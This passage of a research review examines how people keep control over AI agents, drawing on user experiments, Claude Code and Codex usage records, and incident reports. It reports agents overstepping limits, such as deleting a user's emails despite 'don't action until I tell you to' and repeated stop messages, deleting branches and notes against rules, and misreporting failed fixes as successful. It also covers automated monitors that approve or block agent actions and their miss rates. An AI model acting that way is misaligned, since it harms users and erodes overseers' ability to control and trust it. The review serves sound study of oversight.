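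It is also unclear what made the email different. The researchers point out that the assignment check had higher stakes but drew no similar reaction. But in that task the agent only identified the file to submit, and the student could check it before doing anything. The email could not be taken back, reached another person and might have affected the student's reputation. The researchers acknowledge they can't separate these causes, and everyone did the tasks in the same order.

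Each rating came from a single question written for this study. Any single answer includes some random error, for example from a misread word or a different idea of what "4" means. Averaging answers to several questions about the same thing would reduce this error, and four questions would halve it if the errors were independent. Several questions would also let researchers check whether each person's answers agreed. Random error is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between 4.65 and 2.85, but the students may have been stating a general rule about emails rather than reporting how this one felt.

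None of the seven questions was about the sense of agency. The closest was whether students had understood what the agent would do before it acted, since predictability is central to feeling in control in Pacherie's theory. The email task had the lowest score on this question too, but the differences between tasks were not statistically significant.

At the end, 14 of the 20 students rated OpenClaw more capable than an ordinary chatbot and 18 rated it riskier, so at least 12 rated it both more capable and riskier. Users who consider an agent risky do not necessarily feel out of control when using it.

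Showing students a plan would have addressed part of their complaint, but people can misjudge plans. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* describes an experiment by Gaole He and two colleagues in which 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. Their trust in the agent and the quality of their joint work depended on how good the agent's plan was and how involved they were in carrying it out. According to *Assistant or Actor?*, people easily misjudged agents whose plans looked plausible but contained subtle errors.

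### Brain activity while an agent writes code

In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) tried to measure people's state while they worked instead of asking about it afterwards. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Their 11 participants were students with programming experience, and each did two 20-minute sessions.

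In one session, participants used GitHub Copilot Chat, which answered questions and suggested code that they could add to the program themselves. In the other, they used Cursor's agent, which edited the files directly. They worked on a project of their own in one session and on an unfamiliar program in the other.

The researchers took two measures from the EEG. The motivation measure uses the alpha rhythm, brain activity at 8 to 13 cycles per second, which gets weaker when the brain area beneath the electrode is more active. The researchers compared its strength on the two sides of the forehead:

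motivation score = ln(alpha on the right ÷ alpha on the left).

A positive score means the left side is more active, which psychologists associate with being drawn towards an activity. A negative score suggests withdrawal, and zero suggests neither. A score of 0.38, for example, means alpha is about 1.5 times as strong on the right as on the left.

The measure of mental load divides a slower rhythm at the front of the head, theta, by alpha further back. This ratio tends to rise when people have to keep more in mind. The researchers compared it with the same person's ratio at rest:

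load score = ln(ratio while working ÷ ratio at rest).

Zero is the resting level, and a score of 0.94 means that the ratio is about 2.6 times as high as at rest.

On participants' own projects, the median motivation score was −0.04 with the agent and 0.38 with the chat tool. On the unfamiliar program, the median was 0.17 with the agent, while the chat tool produced both strongly positive and strongly negative readings. Overall, 5% of readings were strongly positive or negative with the agent, compared with 21% with the chat tool.

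Schutz and colleagues conclude that participants were largely indifferent to the outcome when the agent made the changes, which they call "interest atrophy". They suggest that people find outcomes less rewarding when those outcomes depend on someone else's choices, and feel less agency when the actions are not their own. But they did not ask participants whether they cared about the result or felt in control. A score near zero might also come from calm concentration, and two short sessions can't show a gradual loss of interest.

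The finding on mental load depends on how one compares the sessions. Nobody used both tools on the same program, because one group used the agent on their own projects and the other used it on the unfamiliar program:

| Group | Load with the chat tool | Load with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Five people who used the agent on their own projects | 0.25 (unfamiliar program) | 0.94 (own project) |
| Six people who used the agent on the unfamiliar program | 0.67 (own project) | 0.49 (unfamiliar program) |

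Load was higher with the agent on each kind of program, but this compares different people. Within the group of six, load was lower with the agent. To separate the tool from the program, suppose that using the agent and working on one's own project each add a fixed amount to the load. The agent's effect is then the average of the two groups' changes:

[(0.94 − 0.25) + (0.49 − 0.67)] ÷ 2 ≈ 0.26.

On these figures, the agent added to mental load, but working on one's own project had a larger effect, at about 0.44.

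Even this estimate is shaky, because the headset failed to record a usable signal in two of the five sessions in which people used the agent on their own projects. The score of 0.94 and the claim that people were indifferent even to their own work with an agent are therefore based on only three people. Their sessions and the others in the analysis provided 7,924 two-second readings, but having many readings per person shows little about how other people would respond. Schutz and colleagues recognise this and describe the EEG results without testing them for significance.

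The people who used the agent on the unfamiliar program also reported more trust in AI. But participants rated their trust only after both sessions, when everyone had used both tools, so the ratings can't show that using an agent increases trust. At most, they suggest that trust depends on which tool people use for which program. With five people in one group and six in the other, one or two who already trusted AI could have produced much of the difference.

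Participants' actions on the screen are stronger evidence. The researchers divided the sessions into rounds, each beginning when the participant wrote a request. Participants read the code in about a third of rounds with the agent and about two-thirds with the chat tool. They looked at the running program in 83% of rounds with the agent and 47% with the chat tool. Their requests changed too, from questions such as "what are the paths to these files?" to instructions such as "Make the shadow a little bigger".

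The drop in reading code was large and statistically significant. It fits the distinction between process-level and goal-level control, since people stopped following how the program worked and instead judged what it did. But the researchers had asked participants to let the agent make the changes, so not all of them freely chose to work this way.

*From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) reports a different result for mental effort. In this experiment, 24 developers used GitHub Copilot either to answer questions or as an agent. With the agent, they finished 61.7% faster and rated their workload 57.4% lower, while the correctness of their code did not change significantly. This result and the EEG result could both be right, because the EEG score measures how hard people are working at a given moment, while people rating a task look back on all of it, and the tasks took much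 less time with the agent. The developers also moved from active collaboration to passive supervision, but the experiment measured workload and behaviour rather than felt control.

### A better program that its maker understands less

Students who hand over more of the programming may also know less about what they made. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, general examples. The chatbot users had to write the code themselves or adapt the examples.

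The students had up to 50 minutes to build a web page with a game similar to noughts and crosses, but with a five-by-five board and two symbols placed per turn. They then answered 12 questions about their own code, which they could not look at except for short extracts in some of the questions. Afterwards, they had 20 minutes to add features, and this time everyone had only the chatbot. The researchers had not told them in advance about the questions or the extra features.

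Agent users finished the game faster and met more of its requirements. They did worse on three of the four kinds of question about the code:

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these named parts are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two extracts is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

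When asked which of two extracts was their own code, agent users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. But they predicted the effect of a change about as well as chatbot users did. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the page behaved but not the code behind it.

The two groups did about equally well at adding features, which might seem to show that understanding didn't matter. But agent users started with better programs, and this may have made up for knowing less about them. The researchers estimated these effects separately. The better starting program raised agent users' scores by about 18 percentage points, and their weaker understanding lowered them by about 20. Other differences added about six, for a total of

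17.7 − 20.4 + 6.5 = 3.8 percentage points.

This total was not distinguishable from zero. The calculation assumes that understanding caused the better scores, although able students may both understand more and score better. It still shows how a good result from an agent can hide that the user has become less able to work on it without one. Bainbridge's theory predicts such a loss after long use, but here it appeared within an hour.

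Agent users could review each edit before keeping it. If they sent another request without deciding, the system kept the edit automatically. This differs slightly from the auto-approve setting, which a user turns on beforehand. The six students who let the system keep an edit this way at least once answered an average of 62% of the questions about their code correctly. The seven who at some point accepted changes file by file averaged 78%, which was still below the chatbot users' average.

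The students who accepted changes file by file had also done better on an earlier test of web programming, so these figures don't show that automatic acceptance harmed understanding. After allowing for this difference, the researchers still found that students who relied more on automatic acceptance understood less, but the groups were very small and overlapped.

Students who at some point rejected an edit or changed it by hand averaged only 66%, about the same as those who clicked to accept everything at once. So people who overrule an agent do not necessarily understand its work. They may reject a change because the game has stopped working, without knowing why.

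How students use the AI's answers may matter too. In an experiment by Anthropic, 52 mostly junior software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library and then took a quiz. Those who showed a better understanding had asked the AI for explanations as well as code, or had asked it about concepts while writing the code themselves. The experiment used an AI assistant rather than an agent.

Balepur and colleagues asked students whether the code felt like their own work, which concerns psychological ownership, and whether they understood it. The study did not measure the sense of agency. Students who rated their understanding higher also tended to answer more questions correctly, so their ratings were fairly accurate. Agent users knew that they understood less than chatbot users did, but still preferred the agent.

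Some of their comments resemble the two feelings. One student said, "I didn't have to think at all." Another complained that agents would "change somewhere unexpected or even destroy the original functions". The researchers classed such complaints as agents getting "out of control". But these were different students, and the complaint is about the agent's behaviour, so the student who made it may still have felt able to control the agent.

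### Vague goals and felt responsibility

Not knowing the details can also be convenient. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) gave participants a chance to lie for money. They saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, whatever the die showed.

In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had to leave the reports to a computer. The researchers compared four ways of doing this:

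| How people made or delegated the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples for the computer to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people gave nearly the same results, although participants could now choose whether to delegate. About half did.

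Someone who turns the dial towards profit can cheat without spelling out the lie, as they would have to when writing a rule such as "if the die shows 2, report 6". Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes cheating morally easier, because people can avoid telling the machine exactly what to do. On this view, some people give up process-level control because they would rather not have decided the details. They may want the money and also want to be able to think that they never told the machine to lie.

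The dial may exaggerate the difference. It had seven settings, and the researchers counted only full accuracy as honest, so someone who set it at random would be counted as honest about 14% of the time, close to the 15% the researchers found. A participant who chose a middle setting may have seen it as a reasonable compromise. In reply, Köbis and colleagues report that their main findings held when they compared the numbers the computer reported instead of sorting people into categories, and when they relabelled the two ends of the dial.

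Only this team asked about felt control. At the end of the first two experiments, participants rated how much control they had over the process of determining the reports and, separately, over the outcome. These two questions come close to separating control over the steps from control over the result. Participants also rated how guilty they felt and how responsible they were for the choices. The researchers could not clearly interpret the answers about moral emotions, and they draw no conclusions from the control ratings.

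The experiments show that vague delegation changed what people asked for, but not that it made them feel less responsible. People may have felt fully responsible and cheated anyway because the dial made cheating quick. The commanders in Caspar and colleagues' experiments gave explicit orders and rated their responsibility in line with their real influence.

The computers in these experiments were not AI agents and followed simple procedures. When 390 other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a language model, only about a quarter asked for dishonest reports, similar to the share with written rules. The result for the dial therefore does not apply directly to written requests to an agent. However, a request such as "get me the biggest refund you can" may still leave the agent to decide how honest to be, whether or not the person intended that.

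After trying both, 74% of those participants said they would rather report the rolls themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. If delegation relieved them of responsibility, most did not value that enough to want to delegate again, at least for a small task they could easily do themselves.

### When a good result is not enough

The students who built the game lost track of much of their code and still preferred the agent. The students who used OpenClaw objected strongly to one email, although most thought it adequate or good. The reactions possibly differed because the first group could look at the game, reject an edit or ask for another until time ran out, while the second group could do nothing once the email was sent. People may not mind losing control over the steps as long as they can still refuse the result. However, these were different people doing very different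 tasks, so the comparison does not test this explanation.

Kumar and Srinivasan's idea that success makes up for lost control over details fits the game better than the email. But the email was also the least successful of OpenClaw's five tasks, so it is not a clear counterexample. Researchers could test whether the decision to accept the result matters separately from success by showing everyone the same well-written email and varying only whether the agent asked before sending it. The people it asked should feel more in control than the others if that decision matters separately, and about equally in control if only success matters.

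Researchers would have to ask about control directly, because being satisfied with a result is different from feeling in control. The student who praised OpenClaw's email was judging the agent's work, and the one who said they didn't have to think was describing how easy the task had been. Neither said they felt in control. The experiments with AI agents show that people can be pleased with a result while objecting to how the agent acted or knowing little about how it works, but not yet that the same person can feel both in control and out of control of the same task.

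## Usage records of deployed agents

Usage records cover people doing their own work, which the experiments could not. They show what people do but not how they feel. Someone who approves forty actions in a row might feel in control, bored or lost, and the record would look the same. Companies that sell agents hold most of the largest sets of records, and nearly all of the records are about programming.

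### More auto-approval and more interruption

Anthropic's February 2026 analysis uses data from Claude Code and from agents that customers build on Claude. In Claude Code, the company could follow whole sessions and count how often people stopped the agent or let it act without asking. For customers' agents, it could see only separate tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command, and it sampled 998,481 of them. Claude categorized the tasks, the reasons for stopping and the degree of human involvement, because privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the underlying data.

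Among people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops.)

Anthropic attributes the increases in both auto-approval and interruptions to a change in how people supervise. Under this explanation, more auto-approval doesn't have to mean less attention. A new user can refuse a request to archive forty newsletters before the agent starts, while an experienced user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt the agent once it has started. Switching from the first method to the second raises both figures, even if the user objects to as many actions as before.

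This move would have to be very powerful to explain the whole increase. Suppose people interrupt a% of turns in sessions with prompts and b% in auto-approved sessions, and that both kinds of session have equally many turns. To match the reported figures,

0.8a + 0.2b = 5 and 0.6a + 0.4b = 9,

which gives a = 1 and b = 21. People would have to interrupt 21 times as often without prompts as with them. More likely, something else changed too. Anthropic itself suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also points out that new users start with prompts switched on, so some of the rise in auto-approve may only show people finding the setting.

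The experienced users were also unusually active. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published it had averaged about five a day. Many people who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it by then, so the rise may partly reflect who stayed.

Claude also classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for 500,000 turns that Claude Code ended itself. These were the most common:

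| Why people interrupted | Share | Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
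| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only the first and last reasons for interrupting are clearly about steering the work, and together they make up 37%. If that share also held for experienced users, they would redirect the agent in about 3% of turns (0.37 × 9%). Stopping a stuck agent is also a form of control, but a person can do it without following any of the agent's work.

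### Who decides what

People were less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks that customers' agents did, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and experienced users, who tend to give the agent more freedom, may also bring more of the complex tasks. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude sometimes labeled tool calls as involving a human when none was involved, but its labels of no involvement were nearly always right.

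Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring the distinction between goal-level and process-level control. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and judged who had made each one. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. The division that Kannar and Junee describe is therefore typical of Claude Code users, although the agent made nearly a third of the planning decisions.

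People who knew more about the task delegated more of it at a time. An expert's prompt led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice's, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. Delegating many steps therefore does not necessarily mean that someone has lost control of the work. However, Claude judged expertise partly by how precisely people gave directions, so these "experts" may just be good at instructing an agent.

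Records from GitHub Copilot show a similar imbalance in individual steps. *87% Agent, 13% Human* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a study of 13.5 million sessions from one week in June 2026. The agent started 87% of the 760.5 million language model calls. The average session had about 56 calls, of which the user started about seven.

### Prompts that people nearly always approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. It describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

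A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive person will approve 97 of them. To find out whether people are reading the requests, someone has to include one that they should refuse.

Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Still, the fall in refusals is consistent with fatigue.

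People are better at catching bad requests when those requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to decide on every action refused 60% of those that overreached. Each participant made only 18 decisions, and seven of them were about overreach. A programmer who has approved sixty harmless requests has much less reason to expect trouble in the next one.

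A permission prompt therefore gives people a power they may not be using. It protects them only if they read and understand the request, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from earlier research that a prompt doesn't ensure they do either. For someone who clicks by habit, the prompt may increase perceived control more than actual control. Or it may do little to increase either, since a person who notices that they have stopped reading could feel less in control with every click. The records don't show which of these effects occurs.

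Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. A rejected plan may only need a small revision, so the 39% doesn't mean that the agent was badly wrong that often. But users evidently read the plans, and they refuse far more often when deciding what the agent should do than when deciding whether it may run a particular command.

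### Corrections after the agent has finished

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent evidence on how people supervise Claude Code. It draws on almost 18,000 sessions with several programming agents, collected from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Much more often, they let the agent finish and then objected. About 46% of their prompts corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken.

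The 46% is approximate because a language model decided which prompts were objections, and its decisions matched human judgements in 79 of the 100 cases the researchers checked. The data also exclude sessions whose output the user abandoned completely, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

In the logs, people also step in before the work starts. Claude Code's action for leaving planning mode makes up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. This fits the high rejection rate for plans, though some events may be counted in both figures.

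Baumann and colleagues and Anthropic report different results on how often the agent asks for clarification. In Anthropic's records, Claude Code asked more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In SWE-chat, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted. Some of the gap may come from definitions, because Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of a special question tool, which would miss a question that Claude typed at the end of an ordinary reply. The users also differ, so neither figure establishes how much the agent's questions help people stay in control.

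Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at what people object to. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for breakdowns that a developer had complained about or corrected. A second pass threw out nearly half of the candidates, which left 16,118. When two experts checked 200 of these, they judged 93% to be genuine. (The sessions include 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies are not fully independent.)

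An episode could belong to more than one category. The most common were:

- breaking an explicit instruction (38%)
- misreading what the developer wanted (27%)
- misreporting the agent's own work, for instance by claiming that a failed fix had succeeded (23%)
- writing faulty code (18%)

About 90% of the 16,118 episodes only took extra effort from the developer or reduced their trust in the agent. Another 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. These developers could mostly still undo what the agent did, even when it didn't follow their instructions.

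Tang and colleagues also report that 91% of the visibly fixed problems needed the developer to push back, while the agent corrected itself in 3%. This probably overstates how much depends on the user, because the researchers counted a breakdown only if the developer had objected, which would usually exclude mistakes the agent quietly fixed itself. They could also see a resolution in only 9% of episodes.

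False reports matter most for the feeling of control, because a developer who believes one will think they got what they asked for. The logs contain only the false reports that somebody caught. Between February 2025 and April 2026, recorded false reports and broken instructions made up a growing share of breakdowns, while breakdowns overall became rarer. A growing share doesn't necessarily mean more cases. For example, if breakdowns fall from 10 to 6 per 100 turns and the share involving broken instructions rises from 30% to 45%, those cases fall from 3 to 2.7 per 100 turns.

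### Software that approves actions instead

The largest change since February is in who approves the agent's actions. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user had already chosen another setting. In this mode, a separate AI model checks risky actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and the agent then tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In October the company announced it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps.

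Many users were already avoiding the permission prompts. In June, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

In the test with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people mostly approved. On an earlier page, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and acknowledged that it is arguably a step backward for anyone who examines every action. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant prompts don't make people safe, but noted that 11% of dangerous commands still got through and wanted more independent confirmation.

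OpenAI made a similar change in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions by Codex. Codex took 9,280 of them inside a restricted area where it needs no permission. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval. A second agent reviewed these instead, approving 713 and refusing seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the seven cases, and the other three reached a person.

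The new defaults make later records harder to interpret. Before August, a Claude Code session without prompts usually meant that somebody had turned them off, which was some evidence of that person's willingness to delegate. Now it may mean only that the user never opened the settings. Any comparison of auto-approve rates from early and late 2026 will therefore reflect Anthropic's change of defaults as well as users' choices.

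### Whether interruption shows active oversight

Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". It also advises policymakers not to require human approval for every action, since experienced users move away from approving each one. The company sells the agent and would benefit if policymakers followed this advice, so its interpretation needs some testing.

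An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment, or had come back and found the agent stuck. A lack of interruptions shows very little, because a user who watches closely and sees nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who isn't watching. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting, but most turns are short.

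The interruption rate doesn't show how many turns needed interrupting. Users who stop nine turns in 100 are supervising well if ten had gone wrong, but they are missing most of the errors if forty had. Anthropic also reports that interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. In that case, stepping in less often counts as progress. Both interpretations could be right, so the rate alone can't measure control.

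SWE-chat partly tests whether people replace approval with interruption as they delegate more. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. If people were making that switch, they should have interrupted more often, but Baumann and colleagues found that interruptions stayed fairly stable from January to September, as did objections after the agent had finished. This suggests that people kept judging results while handing over more of the writing, though the study doesn't follow individual users as they gain experience, which Anthropic's comparison tries to do.

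Watching may also come at the expense of checking. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes as a hypothesis that those who watch the agent and interrupt when needed review approval requests less closely. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents had done. Review of the finished work is patchy too. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 code changes that agents had proposed and projects had accepted in May and June 2026, and 44% had no human reviewer on GitHub. (The person who ran the agent may have read the code before submitting it.)

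Most people can still watch their agents closely, because they run only one at a time. Johnston and colleagues found that in the week before 11 June 2026, about two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never had two tasks running at once. Inside the company, 29% of users had five or more agents running at some point that week. The heaviest 1% of employees ran at least about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. They could interrupt any of those agents, but they can't have watched most of what the agents did.

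## Reports of agents that went past what users allowed

Usage records show when someone stopped an agent, but not what that person thought it was allowed to do. People who report an incident usually describe both the limit they thought they had set and what the agent did anyway, which makes it possible to compare their perceived control with their actual control.

### The boundary a person relies on

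Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 such episodes in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, using public GitHub reports in which users of programming agents describe problems to the developers. Fourteen involved Claude Code, 12 OpenAI's Codex and four Google's Gemini CLI. Yan's central idea is the "perceived control contract", the boundary a user relies on when deciding that an agent can continue without checking back.

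People's sense of what an agent is allowed to do comes from settings, instructions and the agent's past behavior, which differ greatly in how reliably they limit it. Someone with a mailbox agent might turn off deletion in the settings, write "don't touch anything from clients", and notice that the agent has always shown a list before archiving. Software can enforce the setting, but the model may not follow the written instruction, and the agent may archive without showing a list next time. The person may still treat all three as one rule that the agent won't do anything drastic.

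In 12 of the 30 episodes, people had relied on the product's documented behaviour. In another five they had configured a control, in five they had written an instruction, and in one they had relied on the agent's past behaviour. In the other seven, they stated an expectation without giving a basis for it. People almost never said which of these the software would enforce.

Yan sorted the gaps between what people relied on and what the software enforced into four kinds:

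| Kind of gap | Episodes | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear enforcement | 17 | The control worked as built, but the person couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it | A mode for screen sharing silently turned off a user's project permissions for three days |
| Unseen capability | 5 | The person didn't know the agent or tool could do something | A user's sign-in email address ended up in ten saved versions of a project |
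| Written instruction treated as a hard rule | 5 | The person relied on a sentence as if software enforced it | A user asked to see old files before any deletion, and the agent deleted thousands of current notes |
| Broken hard control | 3 | The person understood an enforced control correctly, and it failed | A schedule limited to 17 runs started 116 |

### Deny rules that blocked nothing

One Gemini CLI user wrote rules to stop the agent from ever deleting a branch, which is a separate line of work in a project managed with the version-control program Git. The rules also forbade other dangerous commands. The user checked the program's list, which showed 14 deny rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch on two occasions.

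Another contributor reproduced the failure. Famous077 (2026), in *Fix(policy): fix commandPrefix matching by preserving spaces and hyphens in regex patterns*, attributed it to how the program turned each rule into a search pattern, which added backslashes before the rule's spaces and hyphens. The program then compared this pattern with the command the agent wanted to run, which had no backslashes, so the two never matched. An automated process closed the proposed fix after 14 days because nobody had marked it "help wanted". Yan did not locate the fault in the code, so this explanation remains unconfirmed.

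The user got the branch back from a copy stored elsewhere. They had been wrong to believe they were in control, but the belief was reasonable because they had chosen the right control and confirmed that it was on. They could hardly have done more without asking the agent to delete a branch as a test.

### Safety rules that never loaded

A Claude Code user kept safety rules in files inside a project's subfolders, a documented feature, and expected the rules to apply whenever the agent worked there. But the rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one particular reading tool. In auto mode, the agent had instructions from the software to prefer shell commands (text commands to the operating system), so it edited files in those folders without ever receiving the rules.

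One of these commands put an invisible character into a text file. The damaged file went into the project's version history, its online copy and its backups. The user noticed days later, when Git stopped treating the file as text. Restoring the file from a backup brought the damage back.

Yan counts this as unclear enforcement because the loading mechanism worked as designed. The user could not see that the rules covered one way of opening a file but not another.

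Loading the rules would not have guaranteed that the agent followed them either. Anthropic's documentation describes Claude Code's instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". Anthropic recommends using a hook, code that runs before an action, to block the action whatever the model decides. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* adds that instructions for a subfolder are lost when the software condenses a long session, and reload when the agent next works in that subfolder. By late October, according to the documentation, viewing a file with certain shell commands also loaded the instructions for its folder, which removes part of the problem.

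The user may have been wrong both about whether the rules had loaded and about whether the agent would have to obey them. Another researcher could reasonably have classified the episode as a case of treating a written instruction as a hard rule.

All the counts depend on judgements like this. Yan alone made the final decisions, though an AI assistant proposed some of the codes, and a planned recoding of about a fifth of the episodes to check consistency never took place. The screen-sharing mode is also debatable. It disabled a user's permissions while the program's own diagnostic showed no problem, which many users would call a broken control. Reclassifying two or three such cases would still leave unclear enforcement well ahead, so the general pattern is more secure than the exact ratio of 17 to 3.

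In three episodes, people could not get an agent to do something they had clearly authorised. Some Codex users had chosen the most permissive visible settings, giving the agent full access and setting approval to "never" so that it would not interrupt them. A hidden policy then blocked deletions they had asked for, and because they had turned approvals off, they had no way to approve the deletions.

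### When people noticed

None of the 30 reports described anyone noticing a problem before the action began. Nine people noticed during the action, five noticed afterwards but before it had further effects, and 16 noticed only after damage had occurred.

The zero is less striking than it seems, because Yan included only episodes in which the agent had crossed a boundary or the person had tried and failed to stop it or recover. Someone who refused a dangerous command at a permission prompt would have had no such episode to report. The sample therefore leaves out most cases in which people's control worked.

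The difference between users who noticed during the action and those who noticed only after the damage is more informative, but people are also more likely to write a detailed report when something has gone badly wrong. Still, the late discoveries confirm that people can lose control of an agent for days without feeling it, as the Claude Code user did before Git flagged the damaged file.

### What stopping the agent achieved

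When people tried to step in, they contained the problem fully in six episodes, partly in eight, and not at all in eight. No one tried to step in during five other episodes, and the outcome is unknown in the remaining three.

Some attempts to stop an agent failed because they halted what it was doing without dealing with the cause. One Codex user stopped a stalled process that was condensing the conversation, and the next message started it again. A Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had asked for. The agent stopped editing but then reversed its changes with a Git command that can destroy unsaved work, without checking for any.

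Another Codex user reviewed a safety block and pressed "Continue". The logs recorded 15 identical terminations. The last eight each lasted four to eight seconds, with no actions by the agent. The user could tell that pressing the button changed nothing, whereas most pedestrians can't tell this about the crossing buttons in New York.

In another case, one part of Codex displayed an error although a different part had already made the change. The user had more control than the screen suggested, but the error led them to try again, which duplicated the work.

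Recovery took at least moderate effort in 18 of the 19 episodes for which Yan could judge it. It was often hard to find out what had happened. Several Codex users resumed an interrupted task and saw the conversation jump back to an earlier point, as if their later work had been lost, but that work was still on the disk. The program had failed to read a usage record containing a decimal number, assigned the same record number twice, and stopped updating the display. OpenAI's developers merged a fix in September, but it did not repair histories that were already stuck, so those users had to edit the saved files by hand.

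These users had lost less than they thought, but they risked redoing finished work because they could not see that it was safe. After two restarts, another user had a working button to continue from an old checkpoint, but reasonably decided not to press it because the agent might repeat steps that had already had real effects.

### An inbox that kept emptying

Few of the GitHub reports include much about how people felt. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said more about her reaction to an incident in February 2026. She had been using OpenClaw, the agent that sent the students' emails in the experiment at Virginia Tech, to manage a small test inbox. It had worked well for weeks and gained her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

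She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction, which Willison (2026) reproduces from her posts, included the words "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway. Her screenshots show what she tried from her phone:

- At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on.
- At 6:01 she told the agent not to do that.
- At 6:02 she told it to stop and do nothing.
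- At 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW".

The agent kept issuing commands, including one labelled as trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue wrote that she "had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb". She later told the agent that she could not stop it until she killed all the processes on the computer, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, though an AI system wrote that summary.

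Yue thinks the size of her real inbox triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue working, and that her instruction was lost in the process. If she is right, the test inbox was too small to reveal the problem. Over weeks of use, she had learned to predict the agent in conditions where the instruction survived. On Pacherie's theory, this experience should have made her feel more in control, but it gave her little basis for predicting what would happen in the larger inbox.

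Unlike the students who regretted an email they had asked for, Yue had explicitly told the agent to wait. But she was relying on that instruction and the agent's record of good behaviour, and no software made it wait. Her first attempts to stop the agent were chat messages, so they also depended on the model following instructions. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on what the model did.

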